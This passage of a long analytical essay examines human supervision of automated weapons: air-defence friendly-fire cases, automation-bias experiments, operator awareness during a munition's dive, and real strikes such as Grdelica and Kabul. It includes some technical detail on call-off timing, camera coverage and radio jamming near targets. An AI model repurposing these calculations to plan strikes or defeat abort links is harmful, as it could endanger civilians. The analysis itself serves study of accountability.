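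Even so, the Navy found that sailors across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigators put most of the blame on the ship's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

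The first warnings came from people who had no control over the missiles. At 11:25 the carrier group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, a period that included the second missile's entire flight, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone also reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

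The wording of the order could also have mattered. In US military terminology, "cease fire" has traditionally meant that air-defence missiles already in flight may continue, while "hold fire" means crews should also stop those missiles if they can. The Gettysburg fired SM-2s, most of which a crew can stop by cutting the ship's radar beam.

It is unclear whether anyone on the ship called off the second missile. A few days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", without attributing this to the ship's crew. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Neither the burnout nor the miss shows that the guidance was cut, because anti-air missiles commonly coast for the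 last part of their flight and the pilot was using his afterburners to escape. The jet's two crew members survived either because a sailor cut the guidance with almost no margin or because the missile happened to miss.

The Navy also found that the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the ship from firing at the second jet. That would have been easier than calling off the missile in flight and would not have depended on the missile's guidance.

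The Gettysburg appears to be the latest such case with official timings. Three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait in March 2026, and US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. The command also said that an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Pavithran's *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* reports that the command has not released the sequence of events and that Iran disputes the command's account.

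### Whether the accepted standard has fallen

Before they catalogued loitering munitions, Bode and Watts studied air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) they surveyed automated features in 28 air-defence systems and examined shoot-downs that included the Patriot, Vincennes and flight 752 cases. They argue that militaries added automation gradually over decades, leaving operators to supervise decisions that they had little chance to question. In their view, this practice has already lowered the standard of control that states accept. Bode later warned of the same effect for military AI more widely. Bode and Watts think an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets and what is happening around it, and be able to scrutinise its choices instead of simply trusting them.

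The Tornado crew lacked all three. Hawley, writing as an Army insider, independently supports the wider claim. American law and policy have long required "positive human control" over such systems, but he writes that nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials and developers consider the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

Militaries evidently do tighten control when a failure embarrasses them. The Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire after two mistakes, and Hawley reports that similar restrictions still applied in 2017. The Army changed its training so that crews learn to question the system's classifications. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in the Aegis system. It is less clear how much these measures change the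 operators' work. Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, and that crews in later tests still made the same kinds of mistake, especially when events departed from the script.

### Refusals that nobody counts

Defenders of supervised weapons can reply that this history is a list of failures, because a crew that looked at a strange track, waited and found that it was an airliner would not be the subject of a 152-page report. In the same war as the Patriot shoot-downs, Patriot crews also engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles nine times. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

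How bad Patriot's record looks depends on what its mistakes are compared with. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the region. If every battery could have observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

| Basis of comparison | Total | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | About 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
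| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Engagements, including the two mistakes | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |

The first row greatly overstates the opportunities for error, since no battery could observe the whole region. But the rows are compatible, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, so a system can be wrong about very few friendly aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of its engagements. The last row is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to believe an alert.

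These figures don't show how often the system was wrong and a person stopped it, so they can't measure how well the crews supervised it. The published record is consistent with crews having rejected 18 of 20 dangerous false alarms, a success rate of 90%. It is also consistent with Patriot having produced only the two that led to shoot-downs, in which case supervision failed every time.

In a few known cases, crews correctly held their fire. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it, which became public through the investigation of the other two. The Register quotes a witness from the Iraq war who recalled a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through the door and shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" People do sometimes intervene, though the second case suggests that the crew needed an outsider to make them doubt the screen.

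Failures go uncounted too. Hawley heard of several near misses involving Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, none of which led to a shoot-down. The first US announcement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship had destroyed, and the public learned of the second missile from an anonymous source. The point that successes go uncounted therefore answers the claim that supervision usually fails, but it is not evidence that supervision usually works. Militaries could settle the question by logging every rejected track and abort, as civil aviation does with near misses.

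### What carries over to ground strikes

The operator of a loitering munition normally sees video of the target, whereas these crews saw symbols on a radar screen. The operator also usually loses less by waiting. Both differences favour the operator, so a Patriot crew's failure does not show that an operator watching a truck on video would fail too.

In every case, the crew or the system had misidentified the target before launch. Nothing new, such as a boy on a bicycle, appeared afterwards to give the crew a reason to stop. To call off the missile, they would have had to reject a belief on which they had just acted. This suggests that calling off a strike protects less well against a misidentified target than against a civilian who arrives after launch. The air-defence record is therefore most relevant to munitions whose software proposes the target, but operators who pick their own targets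 can be just as convinced and just as wrong. The Vincennes crew misread information that their system had recorded correctly.

Civilian vehicles can outnumber targets on the ground, much as friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose a munition searches a district with 4,000 civilian trucks and one truck carrying a mortar, and its software mistakes only one civilian truck in a thousand for a mortar carrier. If it examines them all, it will raise about four false alarms for every correct one. Most of its proposals would be mistaken, and an operator who had learned from brochures or easy exercises to trust the software would be wrong to accept them.

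Armed forces can also copy some of the remedies. The confusion over "ready" in 2003 could recur with any munition that has several modes, so the controls should make clear which command allows it to strike. Training should include false targets and aborted strikes, so that operators practise rejecting the software's recommendations. The Gettysburg case is another reason to let more people stop a strike than can order one. For example, a patrol near the target may see a child before the operator does.

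## What the operator needs to know to stop a strike

An operator with enough time to stop a strike may still let it continue. The operator may not see a child near the target because she is outside the picture, may mistake her for a fighter, or may think she is far enough away and not expect her to run towards the target. A working radio link does not prevent these mistakes. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, developed the standard way of telling them apart.

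### Endsley's three levels

Endsley's levels are perception, understanding and foresight, which together make up the continuous awareness that the ICRC expects of a supervisor. For a strike on a truck, they lead to questions like these:

| Level | What the operator has to answer |
|---|---|
| Perception | What is in view? Which vehicle is the munition tracking? Has anyone come into the picture? |
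| Understanding | Is this still the truck that the operator chose? Who is near it? Are the men beside it fighting, surrendering or farming? |
| Foresight | Where will the truck and the people be when the munition lands? Will anyone be inside the blast area? |

An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado perceived the symbol on their screen correctly but misunderstood what it represented. An operator who sees someone on a bicycle and recognises him as a boy may still misjudge how soon he will reach the truck.

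Foresight is especially important for a call-off because the operator has to act on where people will be several seconds later. In the earlier example, an attentive operator needed 6 seconds for the whole call-off. A boy cycling at 5 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, and a car at 54 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres. If the munition is dangerous within 30 metres of its target, the operator has to watch for bicycles within 60 metres of the target and cars within 120 metres.

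An operator ordered to stop a strike for any unexpected person still has to notice if the strike is aimed at the wrong truck.

### What the operator needs to know about the weapon

To judge whether the boy is in danger, the operator also needs to know the munition's current aim point, which may differ from the one the operator marked. If a similar truck drives past, the tracking software may lock onto it instead.

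Even a munition that tracks the right truck may miss. Engineers often describe accuracy by the circular error probable, the distance from the aim point within which half of all shots land. If the errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, about 94 per cent of shots land within twice that distance. With a circular error probable of 3 metres, about 6 shots in 100 would land more than 6 metres from the aim point. The operator has to add this error to the warhead's danger radius, so someone 33 metres from the aim point may not be safe from a warhead that is dangerous within 30 metres. The danger radius also depends on the surroundings, because a thick wall may stop fragments that would cross an open field.

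An operator who doesn't know the last call-off point may give up too early or intervene too late. If the operator of the small munition in the earlier example sends the command 1.5 seconds before impact, the munition receives it with 1 second left to turn and lands about 10 metres from its original aim point. That is too close to spare anyone beside the truck, and it may be closer to the boy than the original aim point was. The operator therefore also needs to know which way the munition will turn and what is there.

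When software does some of the work, the operator also has to know how well it is working. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American research review, lists an AI system's status, the information it has and its projected performance among the things its overseers need to know. For a munition, this would include whether the software is still tracking the truck and whether dust or glare is likely to make it lose the target.

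### What the munition's camera leaves out

The camera in a munition's nose shows a narrowing strip of ground as it approaches the target. The width of the picture at a distance *d* is 2*d* × tan(*θ*/2), where *θ* is the camera's angle of view. Suppose that the angle is 20 degrees, the picture is 640 pixels wide and the munition dives at 50 metres per second:

| Time before impact | Distance to target | Width of the picture | Height of a standing adult on screen |
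|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 500 m | 176 m | 6 pixels |
| 6 s | 300 m | 106 m | 10 pixels |
| 2.2 s | 110 m | 39 m | 28 pixels |

Ten seconds before impact, the operator can see the surroundings, but a person is only a few pixels tall, and a rake would look much like a rifle. At six seconds, when the operator has to start reacting, the picture extends 53 metres to each side of the target and would not show a boy cycling in from 60 metres away. At 2.2 seconds, the last point at which the strike can be called off, people are easier to recognise, but the picture extends only about 19 metres to each side, so part of the 30-metre danger area is out of view.

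A wider lens would show more of the road but make everyone on it smaller in the picture. In a shallow dive, the camera covers more ground in front of and behind the target than to the sides, so someone approaching from the side comes into view later. Walls and trees can hide people from the camera throughout the dive.

Delay makes the picture even less useful. If images take half a second to reach the screen, the munition is 110 metres from the target when the operator sees the view from 135 metres. A countdown to the last call-off point would have to allow for this delay. The boy on the bicycle would also be 2.5 metres further along the road than he appeared.

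A second drone circling nearby can keep the whole area in view during the dive, and its different angle may reveal someone behind a wall. An observer on the ground may know something no camera recorded, such as that a family entered the house before either drone arrived.

However, the operator has to combine the two views. If the munition approaches from the south while the second drone looks from the north, a child on the left of one screen will be on the right of the other. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on displays for controlling groups of drones, calls this a problem of mental rotation. Many control stations make it worse by putting camera feeds, aircraft data and maps in separate windows, so the operator struggles to form a single picture of the scene.

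The second observer can save time by saying an agreed word that means "stop" instead of describing the child and her position. Giving the observer a button that aborts the strike directly would save more time. In either case, the observer must also know the blast area and the last point at which the strike can be called off.

### Redirecting Tomahawks in a simulator

The experiments below tested people on several related tasks, but none asked them to watch video from a diving munition and decide whether to stop it. One of the closest dates from the early 2000s, when the US Navy was preparing to introduce a Tomahawk missile that controllers could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, two engineers, built a simulation to find out how many of these missiles one person could manage.

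The participants were 42 US Navy personnel, who controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. Cummings describes their two screens in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a timeline of launches, impacts and remaining fuel. The other had a table to help choose a new target for each missile, and a chat window for messages and orders. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants stepped in when a target changed.

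People controlling 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The results also suggested that performance falls sharply once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

The finding on awareness is less certain than the one on performance. The experimenters measured awareness by asking questions through the chat window, such as how many missiles would hit their targets by a certain time. In her paper on the chat window, Cummings reported no significant difference in awareness between workload levels. She suggested that the questions might not have been sensitive enough, or that the chat itself had made some people lose track of the missiles.

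Many participants answered chat messages while an urgent retargeting task waited, although the experimenters had told them repeatedly that chat was the least important task. Those who were still answering a message ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to score worse overall (a correlation of −0.29). Cummings considers this result exploratory because the experiment was not designed to test it. The problem would be hard to avoid in a real strike. Telling operators to ignore chat would also be dangerous, because a warning that a bus has stopped beside the target might arrive in the same chat window as routine messages.

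The simulation does not show that one person could safely supervise 12 strikes. The participants worked with a map and a timetable. They didn't have to watch 12 live videos for civilians near each target, which would be much harder.

### Approval, veto and loss of awareness

Sharkey's case against quick approvals relied on an older Tomahawk experiment in which people became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) also tested a veto, in a simulation where each person supervised four drones with different amounts of automation. At the highest level, the software acted unless the person vetoed its choice. This level did best on several measures, but it also increased the number of friendly targets destroyed.

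A military that judged the system by speed or by the number of enemy targets destroyed might therefore prefer the veto and overlook its most serious drawback. The result supports the objection to letting a strike go ahead by default. But the software was choosing actions for the operator, so the result applies less to a munition whose operator has already selected the target and can still call off the strike.

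Researchers also have evidence that people lose track of a task when a machine carries it out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, 30 people worked on a simulated control task with various levels of automation, some of which failed during the trials. While the automation worked, it helped most when it carried out the task. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Something similar could happen to an operator who stops watching the truck closely because the tracking software has followed it perfectly for ten minutes.

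Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* recalls what Endsley later called the "automation conundrum": the better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they need to, because they have fewer chances to practise and less reason to pay attention. The operator of a munition that almost never tracks the wrong vehicle may therefore be poorly prepared to call off the strike when it does. Such a munition may still cause fewer wrongful strikes overall, because its software makes fewer mistakes for the operator to catch.

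### Newer evidence on automation bias

The most relevant recent experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), suggests that training may help people resist bad advice. In May 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

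Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. After they answered, most received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst. They could then change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. When the analysis was limited to trials with wrong AI advice, a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups put the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The second pair of figures is more useful for thinking about strikes because it estimates how often people accept the AI's advice when it is wrong.

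The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). This suggests that telling operators how reliable a munition's software is can improve or worsen their decisions, depending on whether the description is accurate.

Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' better results to military education and experience with AI. They can't establish this from their comparison, because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, the cadets averaged 77 per cent in the practice round, against 52 per cent for the public. The three years between the surveys may also matter, because people became much more familiar with AI during that time.

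The experiment also differs from a call-off in two ways. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas an operator whose software proposes a target may never form one. And the experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act because the machine gave no warning. Failing to act matters more when a child walks towards a target and the software doesn't react.

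Distrust can cause mistakes as well. Kahn and colleagues classified about 45 per cent of trials in both groups as rejections of correct AI advice, though they acknowledge that people may simply have been confident in their first answers. Rejecting correct advice to stop a strike can kill someone, so training that only teaches operators to doubt the machine would be incomplete.

### How many weapons one person can watch

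Researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of machines one person can handle. Dividing the time a machine can work usefully between instructions by the time the operator spends on each instruction gives a rough estimate. If each circling munition needs a 10-second check once a minute, one operator could in theory handle six. Keeping the operator busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, as the Tomahawk simulation suggests, reduces this to four.

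Once a munition starts a 10-second dive, the operator can safely watch only that one. If ten munitions dive at random moments within ten minutes, the chance that at least two dives overlap is about 80 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for three munitions. The software could make each munition wait until the previous dive was over, so ten dives would take at least 100 seconds. That delay would work against a row of parked trucks, but it would defeat the purpose of a coordinated attack such as the one WB Group advertises for its Warmates.

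*GURU* (2026) summarises field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Directing 100 robots towards a general goal is also easier than judging what is beside each of 100 targets.

A sudden change in the number of drones can itself be a problem. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips made little consistent difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse than those who had just watched a group of the same size. Some participants said they felt panicked.

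The participants were members of the public watching coloured shapes, so the exact numbers may not apply to trained crews. But the experiment suggests that danger is likely when jamming or an attack puts one operator out of action and a colleague takes over eight munitions at once. The colleague may need time to adjust before any of them dives.

People may have to check a large number of targets. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The software does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets. The article warns that exhausted staff may start to "rubber-stamp" what the software finds.

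Twelve thousand detections a week is about one every 50 seconds. Checking them properly requires enough staff. If each check takes five minutes, the work takes 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. One person working 40 hours would have 12 seconds for each detection. The workload could be lower, because many detections will never lead to a strike and some may be the same vehicle seen twice. But The Cipher Brief also reports that Ukraine's front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, which makes it harder to find people for this work.

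Evidence that rubber-stamping has already happened is disputed. The Cipher Brief asserts that it has happened in other wars, including in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check suggestions from a targeting system called Lavender were probably wrong. In their view, its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator could take the time to check every target and still apply a standard that allowed too many mistakes.

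A hurried check before launch makes it harder to call off the strike later. An operator who launches a munition at a truck may assume that someone else has established what the truck is, and may watch the dive only for new arrivals. If the original check took 12 seconds, the operator may be the first person to look at the truck carefully, with only a few seconds left to do it.

### Better displays and AI alerts

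Designers could supply much of the missing information on the screen. They could draw the blast area around the aim point, mark the object the munition is tracking and show a countdown to the last call-off point. Software could combine the munition's video with the view from a second drone. It could also estimate where a moving car will be at impact and highlight people who approach while the operator is looking elsewhere.

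Showing operators more information can make their job harder. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on a set of simultaneous tasks, with software that could take over some of the work. Displays that explained what the software was doing and why increased the aviators' workload. The aviators were better able to understand the situation and foresee what would happen when the displays left out these explanations.

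The aviators also understood their tasks better when they chose to hand work to the automation than when it took over on its own. None of the tasks involved weapons, but Vogl and colleagues' advice to show explanations selectively or on demand would suit a munition. While the munition circled, an operator could study why the software matched a truck to the target description. During the dive, the screen could show only the target, the danger area and the time left.

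The main objection to AI alerts is that they replace one dependence on a machine with another. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that reduce mental work also encourage people to hand over their judgement. An operator who expects the software to highlight every child may stop looking for children. The ICRC adds that image-recognition software doesn't understand context and makes mistakes that a person never would. The software may also perform well in demonstrations but fail in smoke, snow or a street full of rubble.

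An invented example shows when the objection is decisive. Suppose that civilians approach the target during 200 strikes. An operator without alerts notices half of them in time. The operator acts on every alert, and the software's mistakes are independent of the operator's:

| Strikes in which nobody notices the civilians | Software detects 95% | Software detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator without alerts | 100 | 100 |
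| Operator who relies entirely on alerts | 10 | 120 |
| Operator who has alerts and keeps looking | 5 | 60 |

If the software is good, even an operator who relies on it completely misses far fewer people than one without it. Relying on it makes things worse only when it detects fewer people than the operator would have noticed alone. The danger is that it may detect 95 per cent of people on the test range and 40 per cent in the first snow, while the operator's trust stays the same. The real figures for the bottom row would probably be worse than those shown, since whatever hides a person from the software may also hide them from the operator.

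Alarms can be worth acting on even when many are false. Suppose that these 200 strikes are among 4,000, and that the better software also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the 3,800 strikes that no civilian approaches. It would then give 190 correct alarms and 190 false ones. By the earlier calculation, an operator who would lose only a munition and an opportunity should stop at about a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful strike, so an alarm that is right half the time is ample reason to stop. But operators who see many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, and troops waiting for the strike may press them to do so.

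Designers could let the software call off the strike when it detects a person, and leave the operator free to call it off at any other time. This would save the seconds an operator needs to react to an alert. The ICRC describes comparable fail-safes in civilian robots, which shut down in specified circumstances without waiting for a person. An automatic abort would not help anyone the software failed to detect, so training would have to include strikes in which a civilian appears and no alarm sounds.

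## Strikes stopped in flight, strikes not stopped, and lost radio links

Real strikes provide better evidence than experiments of how well people can stop a strike, but few of these strikes are public. Armed forces publicise strikes they diverted in time, while journalists and official inquiries uncover most of those nobody stopped.

### Missiles that Israel diverted

On 6 September 2026 the Israeli military fired at a man in Gaza whom it called a member of Hamas's armed wing. Arutz Sheva's *רגע לפני הפגיעה במחבל* reports that the military's footage shows him walking through the strike area. A group of people came towards him while the munition was in flight, and the military steered the munition away.

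Fabian (2026), in *IDF says it diverted munitions in mid-air during Gaza strike*, quotes the military as saying it was "not possible to abort the munition after it had been released". Here "abort" seems to mean cancelling the munition, for example by destroying it in the air. Diverting it was still a call-off, because it stopped the strike on the man. But Israel National News' *Moments before striking terrorist* (2026) reports that the military sent the munition towards a nearby building. It hit a building, and the outlet adds that it is unclear whether civilians were inside. The call-off may have spared the people in the street but killed others.

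An Israeli video from July 2014 shows how hard it can be to find a safe place to divert a missile. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014) gives the soldiers' conversation. They fire at a man who has just left a building, and the missile will take 30 seconds to reach him. With 20 seconds left, one soldier warns that the man may have gone back inside and that they may have to abort. Another can no longer see him. They plan to divert the missile to an open area at the last second, but someone shouts that there are people there. The missile then explodes in an open area, apparently a different one.

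The soldiers first considered the diversion because they had lost sight of their target, although TheBlaze attributes it to civilians entering the area. Unlike most of the air-defence crews, they doubted the basis for the strike soon after launch and said so while there was still time to divert it.

Waiting until the last second preserved the chance of hitting the man but left fewer places to divert the missile. A missile that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared can land up to 250 metres from its original aim point if it starts turning 5 seconds before impact, but only up to 40 metres away if it starts at 2 seconds. A crew that waits that long and then sees people on the open ground it chose may have no other open ground within reach.

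In May 2021, during another round of fighting in Gaza, Israel diverted five missiles in flight, according to Aharon Haliwa, the general then in charge of operations. Israel Hayom reported his account in *Israel did everything possible to avoid civilian casualties in Gaza* (2021). The military sent the missiles into the sea because new intelligence received during the flight made it unclear whether any combatants were at the target. Haliwa stressed that the missiles were among Israel's most advanced and expensive. If his account is accurate, commanders gave them up because of a doubt, which fits the earlier comparison of harms for cases where a delay endangers nobody.

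All three accounts come from the Israeli military, which has an interest in showing that it protects civilians. Haliwa was speaking at a ceremony for the military's new chief spokesperson. The military has also released misleading footage. Truthout's *Israel's Video Justifying Destruction of a Hospital Was From 2009* found that a clip from July 2014, the same month as the diversion video, combined pictures from the 2008–09 war with sound from an unrelated incident. This is a reason to want the full recordings of the diversions, though it doesn't show that they were staged.

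Some published "aborts" happened before the crew had fired, which is too early to count as calling off a strike in flight. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases video of aborted Gaza strikes to prevent civilian casualties* describes three cases from 2014 in which crews saw civilians while preparing to strike and held their fire, which may have saved lives.

Before American crews launch a laser-guided missile such as the Hellfire, they pick a patch of empty ground near the target. If something goes wrong during the flight, they move the laser spot onto that patch, which they call "shifting cold". Choosing the patch beforehand saves them from searching for one with seconds left, as the Israeli soldiers had to. Someone still has to check that the patch is empty when the missile arrives.

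Neither country publishes a count of attempted call-offs, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. The Israeli cases show that crews sometimes divert missiles, but not whether they stop most of the strikes they should or only a few. Fabian notes that many Israeli strikes on operatives in Gaza have caused civilian casualties.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. Both its bombs hit a five-carriage passenger train. At least ten people died, according to the committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia.

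John Hamre, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the weapon was electro-optically guided, which means that a camera in its nose supplied the picture for aiming it. The committee's report, published in 2000, calls the bombs laser-guided, but the video that NATO released was filmed from the bomb's nose, which supports Hamre. The crew could therefore see the target during the flight and steer the bomb.

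General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, explained the first hit at a press conference the next day. The pilot had fired from many miles away and was concentrating on the aim point on a screen about 5 inches across. Clark said the train appeared on the screen less than a second before impact, too late for the pilot to turn the bomb away.

Clark played the video to reporters. In January 2000 the German newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that it had run at about three times its real speed, which NATO blamed on a technical fault in copying. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the footage, argued that the crew had much more time to react than NATO had claimed. The tribunal's committee replied that even on his figures the crew probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds. At triple speed, 8 seconds pass in less than 3, so viewers would have underestimated how long the crew had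 to react.

The operator of the cruise missile in the earlier example also had about 8 seconds, which was too little time to make it miss by 200 metres. If the bomb could turn as sharply and had to miss by only 50 metres, the crew would have had 5.3 seconds to react, more than the 3.8 assumed for an attentive operator. A heavy bomb probably turns less sharply, which would leave the crew less time. The blast might still have killed passengers from 50 metres away, but the bomb would not have cut a carriage in half, as the first one did.

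The bomb's camera also gave the crew too narrow a view to warn them of the train. At 72 kilometres an hour, a train is 1.2 kilometres from a bridge one minute before it arrives. A second aircraft watching the line, or a planner with a timetable, might have warned the crew.

The crew had time to decide against dropping the second bomb and could have kept it on the aircraft. By Clark's account, the pilot realised that he had hit a train, then flew round again and aimed at the other end of the bridge because he believed he still had to destroy it. Smoke and cloud obscured the view, and the train had slid forward into the path of the bomb. The committee cites an estimate that the bridge was only about 50 metres long, and the crew knew that a damaged passenger train was on or near it. The committee's members disagreed about whether releasing the second bomb was reckless, but agreed to recommend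 no criminal investigation.

The call-off came too late for the first bomb, if the crew recognised the train at all. The second bomb shows that a crew with plenty of time and direct knowledge that civilians are present may carry on because the mission is unfinished, and a better data link would not have changed that decision.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport. The strike team believed the driver was preparing another bombing. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

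Two military inquiries examined the strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, summarised his findings in November 2021. The New York Times sued for the records of an earlier investigation by US Central Command, and in January 2023 it reported what it found in 66 partly redacted pages.

Drones had followed the car for about eight hours before launch. Analysts mistook ordinary stops and the loading of containers for signs of a bomb plot. Said found that the drone video showed a child in the strike area about two minutes before launch, although he said viewers would miss the child unless they were looking for one. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief.

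While the missile was in flight, the CIA warned that civilians were probably in the area and that children might be inside the car. CNN reported in September 2021 that the warning came seconds before the missile hit, too late to help.

Analysts reported within minutes of impact that the strike might have killed civilians, according to the Central Command records. Within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. Military leaders still defended the strike in public for more than two weeks before acknowledging the mistake on 17 September.

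A Hellfire fired from 8 kilometres away flies for about 37 seconds, so a crew may have time to divert it by moving the laser spot. But a warning from another agency has to reach the strike team and then the crew. If passing it on takes 15 seconds, a warning given 10 seconds before impact arrives too late. The crew also needs somewhere else to send the missile, and houses surrounded the courtyard.

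The better opportunity to stop the strike came two minutes before launch, when the child was already visible on the video. Two minutes is 20 times the six seconds an attentive operator might need to call off a strike in flight, and waiting to launch would have been enough. Said recommended placing someone with the strike team to challenge its conclusions. That person could also have watched for civilians while everyone else watched the car.

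### Why links fail close to the target

An operator with good information and enough time can still lose the connection to the weapon. Most data links need a nearly clear line of sight between two antennas. Over flat ground, the horizon for a drone at a height of *h* metres is about 3.6 × √*h* kilometres away, which is 36 kilometres at 100 metres up and 11 kilometres at 10 metres up. Hills and buildings shorten the range further, so the link often breaks as a weapon descends behind them.

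Jamming also grows stronger near a defended target. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal at the weapon's receiver, and in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from a munition and a jammer beside the target is 500 metres from it. If both transmit with the same power in all directions, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times as strong. Engineers can counter this with directional antennas or rapid frequency changes, but the jammer's signal still grows stronger relative to the operator's as the weapon approaches.

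The images and the commands travel in opposite directions, so one can fail without the other. A jammer at the target mainly disrupts the commands, because they have to reach a receiver near the jammer. An operator far away may then see a child clearly on the screen but be unable to turn the munition away. If the jammer is near the operator instead, the screen may go blank while the munition still responds to commands.

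Bellini (2026) reported in July, in *Drone attacks target gas stations and civilians in Kharkiv, Ukraine*, that Kharkiv was within range of Russian drones that cannot be jammed. That description could fit drones on an optical fibre, whose operators can watch and steer until impact unless the fibre breaks, or drones flown by software with no link, which nobody can call off.

### Tracking a target and choosing one

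Drones in Ukraine finish attacks without a radio link in two ways. In the more common one, an operator picks a target and software steers the drone over the last part of the flight. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* contrasts this with a newer one, in which the drone flies to an assigned area, searches its camera images for the kinds of object it has been trained to detect, and chooses one to attack.

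Without a radio link, nobody can call off the strike, whether a person or the drone chose the target. A drone that only tracks a target may hit a boy who cycles up to it, but at least a person chose the target, whereas a drone that chooses for itself may hit a truck that no person has ever looked at.

Outsiders can't reliably tell from a successful hit whether a person or the drone chose the target. Rzeczpospolita points out that even a drone without a control antenna might have flown a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Announcements by the users are equally hard to interpret. Rambler's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* mentions a Russian drone, the Veses-15, that will supposedly pursue a target on its own if it loses its radio link. This suggests tracking, but the claim doesn't specify who or what selects the target.

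### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage believed that software had chosen the drone's final target.

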